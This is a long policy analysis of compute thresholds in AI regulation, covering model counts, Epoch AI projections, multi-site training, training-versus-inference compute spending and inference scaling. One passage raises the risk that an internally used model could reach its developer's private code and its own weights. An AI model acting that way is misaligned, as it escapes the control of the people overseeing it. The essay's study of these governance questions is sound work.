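Epoch AI maintains a list of publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. By mid-2025 it contained 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield had counted three or four in March 2024. Some of the increase comes from a more thorough search, since Epoch's list includes models such as GPT-4 Turbo that already existed then.

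The 33 models came from 12 developers. Most of these developers were large American technology companies or well-known AI laboratories, but the others included the French company Mistral, three Chinese companies and the state oil company Saudi Aramco. The European threshold therefore no longer applied only to the largest AI laboratories within about a year of the AI Act's adoption.

The same list has only two models above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26, and speculatively puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. According to Epoch, xAI's next model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 and is the largest known training run.

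Evidence for 2026 is limited. Mondaq wrote in July that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, but gave no source. Developers publish so little that Epoch often has to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move many models across a threshold.

The projections Mondaq cited, of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, match those in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025). Epoch published them before GPT-5 came out and well over a year before Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models.

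To make the projections, Epoch first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from three things: how much developers would spend on hardware, how much computing speed a dollar would buy, and how long training would last. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one in roughly the way they had been since 2010. Finally, it projected how many notable models developers would release each year and counted how many of them would be above each threshold. It did this for three scenarios:

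| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

In Epoch's median scenario, there would have been about ten such models by the start of 2026. If Mondaq is right that there were only a handful in July 2026, the number is growing more slowly than in that scenario and is closer to the conservative one. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests slower growth. But some developers may have trained larger models without saying so.

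The projections also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch counts each new large training run once, so it counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3 more post-training. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models. Epoch also counts only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record on a benchmark. This excludes few models near the frontier but many far below it. In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10^23 operations and considered only 156 of them notable.

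### Why a fixed threshold covers more models and misses more capability

A fixed compute threshold set at the frontier falls behind it as training runs grow. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, so after three years a model at the threshold takes only about 1% as much compute as the largest one. Companies well behind the leader can then cross the threshold too. By 2030, 10^26 operations would be about average for a notable model.

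Falling hardware prices are a minor cause of this growth in Epoch's analysis. Epoch expects the computing speed that a dollar buys to improve only about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the cost of a given training run would take almost nine years to fall tenfold. The number of models above 10^26 depends much more on how many models developers release and how far most of them are behind the largest in training compute.

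As training methods become more efficient, California's threshold of 10^26 operations misses models it was meant to cover. GPT-5 may already be one. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, and GPT-5 probably took less. Grok 4 took about five times the threshold, but Transformer reported that observers did not consider it markedly better than GPT-5. If these estimates are right, the threshold would cover Grok 4 but leave out a model that was about as good.

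Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models but also more of the efficient, capable ones, and it might not keep the number of covered models down for long. In Epoch's median scenario, models above 10^27 appear about a year after the first above 10^26, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as some people at Anthropic now favour, would cover more of the efficient models but also many companies behind the frontier. No threshold fixes both problems, because they come from different trends.

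### Training spread over many sites

So far, most large training runs have taken place in big clusters that a government can find. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball suggests that dividing a run among many data centres could hide its size from the state.

The main technical obstacle to splitting a training run across sites is communication. During training, chips repeatedly compute adjustments to the model's parameters and must share them before continuing. In the later part of its training, Llama 3.1 405B took one such step per 16 million tokens, or about every six seconds on 16,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of adjustments is 810 gigabytes. Sending it between two sites at 100 gigabits a second would take 65 seconds, so the chips would spend about ten times as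 long waiting as working. Over a fast home connection of 1 gigabit a second, each exchange would take almost two hours.

Developers can pay for faster connections or communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites in the Llama example exchanged results every 500 steps, they would communicate once every 51 minutes, and the 65-second wait would hardly matter. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective. DeepMind tested the method on models far smaller than Llama.

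Distance causes a separate delay that faster equipment can't remove. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Sites that exchange results once a minute can tolerate this delay, but chips that split a single layer of the model have to communicate many times within each training step, so they need to be close together.

Large companies have already trained models across several of their own sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Epoch estimates that these models took 5.0 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so multi-site training runs have probably exceeded the European threshold. Groups that pool scattered computers over the internet have worked on a much smaller scale. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with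 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. That comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

Spreading a run over many sites doesn't change how many operations it uses, so a model trained that way with 10^26 operations is still a frontier model under the state laws. Ball's title is therefore an overstatement. But an undeclared run is harder for a government to find when it is spread out. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 37 megawatts in one place, but only about 9 at each of four sites. The 2023 executive order required owners to report only clusters within a single data centre, so a developer could have avoided that rule by dividing its chips among several data centres.

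Ball's argument is strongest against rules that require cloud providers to identify customers who rent more than a set amount of compute. A customer could rent less than that amount from each of several providers and use all of them at once. Each provider could measure the speed of only its own share of the computing, so the authorities would have to combine records from different companies. Ball acknowledges that nobody knew whether training could work across data centres with different owners or different types of chip. He isn't very worried about leading American companies doing this, and he thinks millions of personal computers will probably never train a frontier model together.

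Those leading companies also have little need to split a run of only 10^26 operations across several sites. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. By June 2025 the largest had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about ten days at 40% of peak speed. A company would use several sites mainly for a much larger run, or because no single site could supply enough power. For smaller runs, one of the few reasons to use several sites would be to hide the run.

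### Whether compute rules protect the largest companies

A law that applies to only a few companies can help keep their number small. Safety staff, reports and audits cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.01%. The larger company might welcome a law that hinders its smaller competitors more.

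According to Mondaq, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act and, on the day it passed the state House, published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states. A company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to prefer three similar laws to three different ones, so the endorsement is weak evidence that OpenAI wants to keep competitors out, though critics could take it as a sign that the rules suit incumbents.

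The usual reply is that high thresholds spare small companies. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance, and their first safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing. A threshold of 10^26 operations does this well, because renting that much compute would have cost about $520 million at early 2024 prices, and a company that can afford that can afford $5 million for compliance. If rental prices fall as fast as Epoch expects hardware to improve, the same run will still cost about $110 million in early 2030. Ball's worry that a fixed threshold will eventually burden start-ups is therefore reasonable for well-funded ones, but not for a firm with a few dozen employees and ordinary revenue.

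The $500 million revenue test in California and Illinois further protects small companies. But revenue is an imperfect measure of size, because an AI laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. It could then train one of the world's largest models and have only the lighter duties.

A high threshold does less to protect competition when a government regulates access to chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent compute to AI developers and also build their own models. If the law requires them to monitor large training runs and refuse certain customers, they may learn about a competitor's plans and gain a lawful reason to turn it away. The threshold would exempt small developers from the monitoring, but not the companies most able to challenge the cloud providers.

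## Is training where most compute is spent?

The fifth premise of the case for compute governance is that a developer must spend a large amount of compute on training before anyone can use the model. People often shorten this to "most compute goes to training", which can mean at least five things:

| Claim | Evidence to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One training run takes more compute than one use of the model | True, by a factor of millions or billions |
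| Training a model takes more compute than all the use it ever gets | False for popular models, true for little-used ones |
| A developer spends more on R&D compute than on running models for users | True of OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in early 2026; roughly even at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Final training runs take most R&D compute | False for the three companies with estimates, measured by spending |
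| Training takes most of the world's AI compute | Probably false, though nobody has measured it |

The case for regulating at the training stage depends mainly on the first of these claims, but people often use evidence against the other claims to argue against it.

### One training run and one use

A trained model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 8.1 × 10^11 operations per token, so a question and answer totalling 1,000 tokens take about 8 × 10^14. Training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 47 billion times as many. Even an AI agent that processed 10 million tokens on a programming job would use less than a four-millionth of the training compute.

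### A model's training and its lifetime use

The ratio above also shows how much use it takes to overtake training. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, a figure that Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, also use, while running the model takes only the two of the forward pass. If a model has N parameters, its developer trained it on D tokens, and it has since processed T tokens for users, then use has overtaken training once

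2 × N × T > 6 × N × D

which simplifies to

T > 3 × D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the break-even point depends only on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so running the model takes more total compute than training it did once it has processed about 47 trillion tokens.

A popular service can reach that figure quickly. OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI. Assuming each of them accounts for 1,000 tokens a day, the service would process a trillion tokens daily, and a model with as much training data as Llama would break even in 47 days. A company that processed a billion tokens a day with the same model would need about 128 years.

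Three complications move the break-even point:

- **Reinforcement learning** adds to training compute and so delays it. The model in the earlier counting example, with 20 trillion tokens of pre-training data, would break even at 60 trillion tokens on pre-training alone and at about 78 trillion with its reinforcement learning included.
- **Long passages** bring it forward. By the formula that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use, attention would add about half as much again to the cost of each token if Llama worked on passages of 100,000 tokens, far longer than most of those in its training.
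- **Low utilisation** brings it forward in money and chip time, though not in operations. Chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text than when they train a model. If utilisation were 30% in training and 10% in use, Llama's use would have taken as many chip-hours as its training after only 15.6 trillion tokens.

Some of the disagreement about whether training or use takes more compute comes from models that few people used. People have cited BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as evidence that training takes most of the compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call this misleading because few people were using the model. Training BLOOM caused about 50.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, including those from making the hardware, and each use caused at least 368 milligrams, so about 137 million uses would match the emissions from training. A service handling a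 billion requests a day would reach that number in a little over three hours.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody knows in advance how much the model will be used over its lifetime, so lifetime use would make a poor basis for a law. If the model's weights are published, its lifetime use remains unknown even afterwards, because people run their own copies and don't report how many tokens they process.

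### What developers spend on R&D and on users

A developer's spending covers all its models, including those still in development. Reported figures allow a rough split for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate is based on documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, R&D compute came to $6 billion.

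These figures presumably leave out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch suggests this may have been less than OpenAI's own inference compute, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents. Even if the two were equal, they would have totaled $3.6 billion, less than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. That split excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Another Epoch AI estimate suggests that including it would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most, which would lower R&D's share to about 40%, or a third at the upper limit. Whether to include it is debatable, since OpenAI receives some of the revenue but doesn't control the machines.

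The newest evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its planned sale of shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses it to divide the company's spending on compute and infrastructure:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
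| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

*Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the same totals. *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, on the Swedish news site Dagens PS, cites a *Financial Times* report that about a quarter of Anthropic's computing capacity goes to paying customers. That figure agrees with the filing but may not be independent of it.

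R&D's share of OpenAI's own compute spending fell from about 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025, while the share that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use rose. So there is no sign yet of a general shift among frontier developers from R&D to inference, or the reverse.

Anthropic's split depends partly on its accounting. The company manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. It says customers want more than it can supply, so with more chips it might have spent a larger share on serving them. Like OpenAI's figures, the split may also leave out inference that cloud companies run on Anthropic's models. Epoch AI estimated that including this would have raised Anthropic's total compute by roughly 25% at the end of 2025. If that still held in 2026, training, research and internal use would fall to about 53%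 of the total, still a majority.

The largest category also covers much more than training. It includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is inference. That use may be substantial, since thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Research also involves inference, because developers run models to generate synthetic data and practice attempts for reinforcement learning. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic spends more on R&D and internal use than on serving customers, but not that it performs more operations for training than for inference.

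Anthropic's spending has also grown a lot since the period in the table. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the split for the first half of the year may already be out of date.

### Final runs and the rest of R&D

Even within R&D, most compute spending goes to work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Developers also test ideas at several scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the share spent on final runs at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

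| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the number of operations used to train each released model into chip-hours, using the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation. They multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They compared the resulting cost with spending from a period that began and ended one quarter earlier, because a developer pays for a model's training before releasing it.

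For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI estimated the cost from the hardware instead. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, at the same range of prices. The cost is about $130 million if all the low values are used and about $1.2 billion if all the high values are. The 9.6% figure for OpenAI is therefore much less precise than it looks, although even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the company's R&D compute spending.

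The Chinese figures are uncertain too. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes the cost of developing them. Z.ai reported only what it paid other companies for computing services, not the cost of its own machines. Including that cost would probably lower its share for final runs.

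All three shares measure money, while a compute threshold counts operations. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on them usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Final runs must therefore have a higher share of operations than of spending, but at OpenAI that share was probably still less than half. If chip prices were the same throughout, OpenAI's final runs would have needed more than nine times the utilisation of its other R&D to account for most of the operations. The figure is about seven times at Z.ai but only about three and a half at MiniMax, where the conclusion is less certain.

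A company's R&D spending can now far exceed the cost of training any one model. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million. The $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 31 such runs. A company can therefore have a large R&D budget without training any model above the 10^26 threshold, so a regulator can't infer the size of its models from its compute bill.

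A competitor can skip many of the experiments that a leading company runs. Denain and Wu point out that it can learn which methods work from publications, rumours or the behaviour of a leading model. It should then be able to spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's figure fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. If the idea is right, a follower could match OpenAI's 2024 models for much less than $5 billion. This is a reason for regulators to count the compute in the final run instead of a company's whole R&D budget, since a follower that copied everything else would still have to train the model.

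### The world's AI compute

An objection to basing governance on training compute might begin with the large share of the world's AI compute that goes to inference. Sastry and colleagues already accepted that point in 2024, comparing it to the way operating costs overtake the initial cost of many large projects.

The figures they relied on are now old:

| Company | Inference share | What the figure measures |
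|---|---|---|
| Google | 60% | Energy used for machine learning, 2019 to 2021 |
| Nvidia | 80–90% | The company's estimate, in a paper from 2021 |
| Amazon Web Services | 90% | The company's estimate of its own workload, in the same paper |

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also cite a 65% share that Meta reported for a language model in 2022. These shares all describe the industry before ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Machine learning then meant mostly search, translation, recommendations and similar services, and it accounted for only about 15% of Google's total energy use.

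Nobody has published an equivalent figure for 2026, but the estimates for individual developers allow a rough calculation. The five developers with the most compute used about 38 to 51% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If all five spent two-thirds of it on R&D, as Anthropic did a few months later, their R&D would account for about 25 to 34% of the world's compute. Everyone else would then have to spend between a third and two-fifths of their compute on R&D for its worldwide share to reach half. This is possible, since Google's old figures imply that training took 40% of its machine-learning energy. But two-thirds is probably too high for the five developers, given OpenAI's even split in 2025, and some of their R&D was inference. Epoch AI also lists running openly released language models among the likely uses of the remaining compute.

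Final training runs, which are mainly what a compute threshold counts, are a much smaller part of the total. Even at MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the highest Denain and Wu found, the five developers' final runs would have used only about 6 to 8% of the world's AI compute.

### The argument for acting before deployment

Most industries face rules on how people use a product, or liability for the harm it causes. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules for AI but argue that they can't prevent the most severe harms on their own. Their argument depends on how compute is divided up, and hardly at all on how much goes to each stage.

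Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute for a single purpose, while inference divides into small pieces that different people can run in different places. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for weeks on up to 16,000 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, so it fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each and can run on those 16 chips. All the copies together may use more compute than training did, but no single copy has to use enough chips to attract attention. Developers can reduce the number of chips further by compressing the model or distilling it into a smaller one.

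A government that regulated only deployment would struggle to find every copy of a dangerous model once the weights had spread. Criminals or hostile states might hold some of the copies, and they would have little reason to fear the government's penalties. The developer could not recall the model either, because it would not know who held copies and could not make them delete the files.

Sastry and colleagues argue that harm may have little to do with the size or setting of a deployment, so a regulator who concentrated on the largest deployments, or on sensitive ones such as those that control a power grid, could miss dangerous uses. If a model designed a new pathogen for one user, that user could send the design to anyone. A computer virus could spread far beyond the machine on which a model wrote it. Either task might take less compute than an ordinary day's work by a programming agent,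 so inference compute is a poor guide to which uses are dangerous.

They conclude from this that governments also need to regulate development, and that compute is the most practical input to watch. They compare this approach with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers both chemical weapons and the chemicals people can use to make them. Waiting until a model's public release may be too late, because its weights can be stolen as soon as they exist.

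The argument is strongest for models whose weights become public or get stolen. It is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers or those of a few cloud companies, because the developer can still refuse customers, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Sastry and colleagues themselves suggest that regulators could work with cloud companies to shut down a harmful system quickly, provided someone can trace the harm to a particular model. If the security of the weights were excellent, a government could leave more of its regulation until deployment, but it would still need a way to check that security before then.

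The argument also doesn't justify regulating everything at the training stage. One of the paper's own safeguards is to reserve compute-based controls for risks that justify action in advance. A model that rejects job applicants unfairly causes harm, but a government can investigate the employer and order it to stop and compensate the applicants. The case for acting earlier depends on the harm being severe and hard to reverse.

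The pathogen example is also a problem for compute thresholds, since a specialised biological model could do the same damage after a fairly small training run. Scrutiny during training can miss later changes, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards or the use of more compute on each task. An assessment before release would have to allow for both.

### Models used only inside the company

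A developer can use a model internally without releasing it, for example to write code, run experiments or help train a successor. Rules that take effect only when a model is publicly released would not cover this use, and Sastry and colleagues warn that its risks may be greater than those of a released model. Without proper security, an internal model could more easily reach the company's private code and data, including its own weights.

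Regulation based on training compute should be well suited to covering models that are never released, since training a model takes the same number of operations whether or not the developer releases it. But California's law requires public transparency reports only when a model is released. Large developers must report the risks of internal use to the state, but the public may learn nothing about a model that stays inside the company.

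Thresholds are also harder to apply to internal models. The "final training run" usually means the run or runs that produced a released version. If a model is never released, someone has to decide when an experiment has become a finished model. A developer might describe a large run as research while its staff rely on the result every day. Nobody could tell from the developer's spending, because internal use is grouped with training and research, as in Anthropic's accounts. A cloud company might see that a developer was running a model without knowing whether the users were customers, employees or other AI systems.

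METR's review of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how much outsiders depend on access. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and shared benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote in response that outsiders find it hard to judge the speed of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster, and he acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. A compute threshold could identify Anthropic as worth examining, but METR needed the company's cooperation to find out what was happening inside it.

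## When more capability is bought at the time of use

A model's performance depends partly on how much compute people use to run it, which can differ enormously between tasks and isn't counted in its training compute. Researchers use the term inference scaling for getting better results from a trained model by using more compute each time it runs. Toby Ord set out what this could mean for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and expanded the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He wrote that if most future gains come from inference, training compute will be a weaker indicator of which models are dangerous.

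### Reasoning, repetition and agents

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential from parallel scaling. In sequential scaling, the model works on a single answer for longer, writing out intermediate steps and correcting its mistakes. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and the final answer might be the one a scoring program rates highest or the one that comes up most often. AI agents combine the two. An agent can work for days on one job, running programs, dropping approaches that fail and handing parts of the job to copies of itself.

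The idea is older than language models. The Go program AlphaGo Zero considers thousands of possible continuations before each move. With this search, its Elo rating was about 5,185, according to Ord, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Without the search, the same network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

A language model's accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of inference compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. In 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with a chart of its scores on a mathematics exam. Using about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

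A model usually needs some extra training before it can make good use of long reasoning. To separate the two effects, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed Anthropic had built it from. He estimated what the reasoning model would have scored if its answers had been as short as the older model's. He credited the improvement up to that point to training and the rest to longer reasoning:

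| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. The comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and training partly explains the results in the second column, since the older model couldn't have used the extra tokens as well. But users get most of the improvement only if someone pays for those tokens each time they use the model.

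### A hundred attempts at a 2% chance

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Its odds are better than even after 35 attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore make a model likely to succeed at a task it almost always fails on a single try, without further training.

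This helps only if someone can recognise a correct answer. About two of the 100 attempts would be correct, so a person who picked one at random would still be right only 2% of the time. Taking the most common answer wouldn't help either if the model made one particular mistake ten times. Repetition works well in programming, where a computer can run each program against a set of tests, and in formal mathematics, where it can check each proof. It helps much less with a business strategy or a medical diagnosis, where checking an answer can be as hard as producing it.

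The attempts also have to be independent. A 2% success rate on a set of 100 problems could mean that the model has a 2% chance of solving each one. It could also mean that the model always solves two and never solves the other 98, in which case 100 attempts at each problem would still solve only those two.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

For example, Epoch AI published a test in September 2026 that gave AI agents 68 unsolved problems Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An agent had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and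 that four other recent models, with the same budget, solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many of them with larger budgets. These attempts were less systematic, but they show what more money bought. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list every success:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
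| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra found solutions to two problems for under $300, to four for under $500 and to all five for under $700, counting only the successful attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original test. The number of solved problems rose from two to five, so the average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000.

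The successes were also concentrated on a few problems. Astra made another 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them. Altogether it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, the successes would have fallen on about 13 different problems instead of five. If each of those 172 attempts had had even a 2% chance of success, Astra would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one more problem. Repetition helped a lot on three problems that Astra could sometimes solve, but little or not at all on those it never solved.

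The test probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because they also had to write their proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. So even in the field where checking is most reliable, preparing an answer for the checker can take more work than finding it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs that month. Companies rarely disclose their failures, so their results are hard to compare with Epoch's. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra in August, it acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems but did not give their number or cost, as eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made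 10 Math Advances* pointed out.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

A regulator would like to know how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, made the first broad set of estimates, before reasoning models existed. They studied five techniques and found that the answer depended on the task:

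| Kind of task | Increase in compute per use | Training compute it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About a factor of 10 |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About a factor of 100 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 |

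They had seen the largest gains only in programming and formal mathematics, and did not expect many economically important tasks to be like that. They also found that combining techniques usually gave less than the sum of their separate gains, because many of the techniques work in the same way.

Ord wrote in 2025 that ten times as much inference compute could be worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, though gains often levelled off after an increase of a few orders of magnitude. He took the 3 to 10 figure from the 2023 study, so it is not independent evidence. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), more recently estimated that a non-reasoning model would need ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size on three mathematics and science benchmarks. This estimate covers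 the whole change from one kind of model to the other, including the extra training, so we can't infer from it what a further tenfold increase in inference would be worth.

Ord has also compared inference with reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from 100 times as much inference. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI advises caution about this figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, there were few data points, and newer training methods have more than doubled the rate of improvement in smaller experiments.

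The Erdős results don't provide an exchange rate either, because they compare budgets rather than amounts of training compute. They do suggest that the rate can be zero, since Astra didn't solve 63 of the 68 problems at any budget Epoch tried.

### Whether high inference costs last

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users. Ord stresses that inference scaling is different, since a model that needs 100 times as much compute to answer a question needs it every time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted that this would end the period in which rich and poor people used much the same AI. OpenAI was already introducing a subscription at ten times the usual price.

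Epoch AI agrees that newly possible tasks can be expensive but doubts that they stay expensive. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on better chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, a rate of a little over fivefold a year.

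Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 to $2,000 in two years. Epoch acknowledges that the trend could slow, because very small models may never have strong general abilities. The trend may also look faster than it is, since models trained to imitate others do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work.

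Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes another part of Ord's case, that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is rising exponentially. It compared the cost of using an AI model for a task with the cost of paying a person to do it. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen from one frontier model to the next, for tasks of the length that each model completes half the time. Even when it limited spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could manage doubled about every three months.

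In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood uses "inference scaling" to mean paying a larger fraction of what a human would cost for the same task to get a better result. A bigger bill alone doesn't show that capability came from inference scaling, because a week's work costs more than an hour's work whoever does it. Redwood argues that little of the recent progress of agents has come from inference scaling in this sense.

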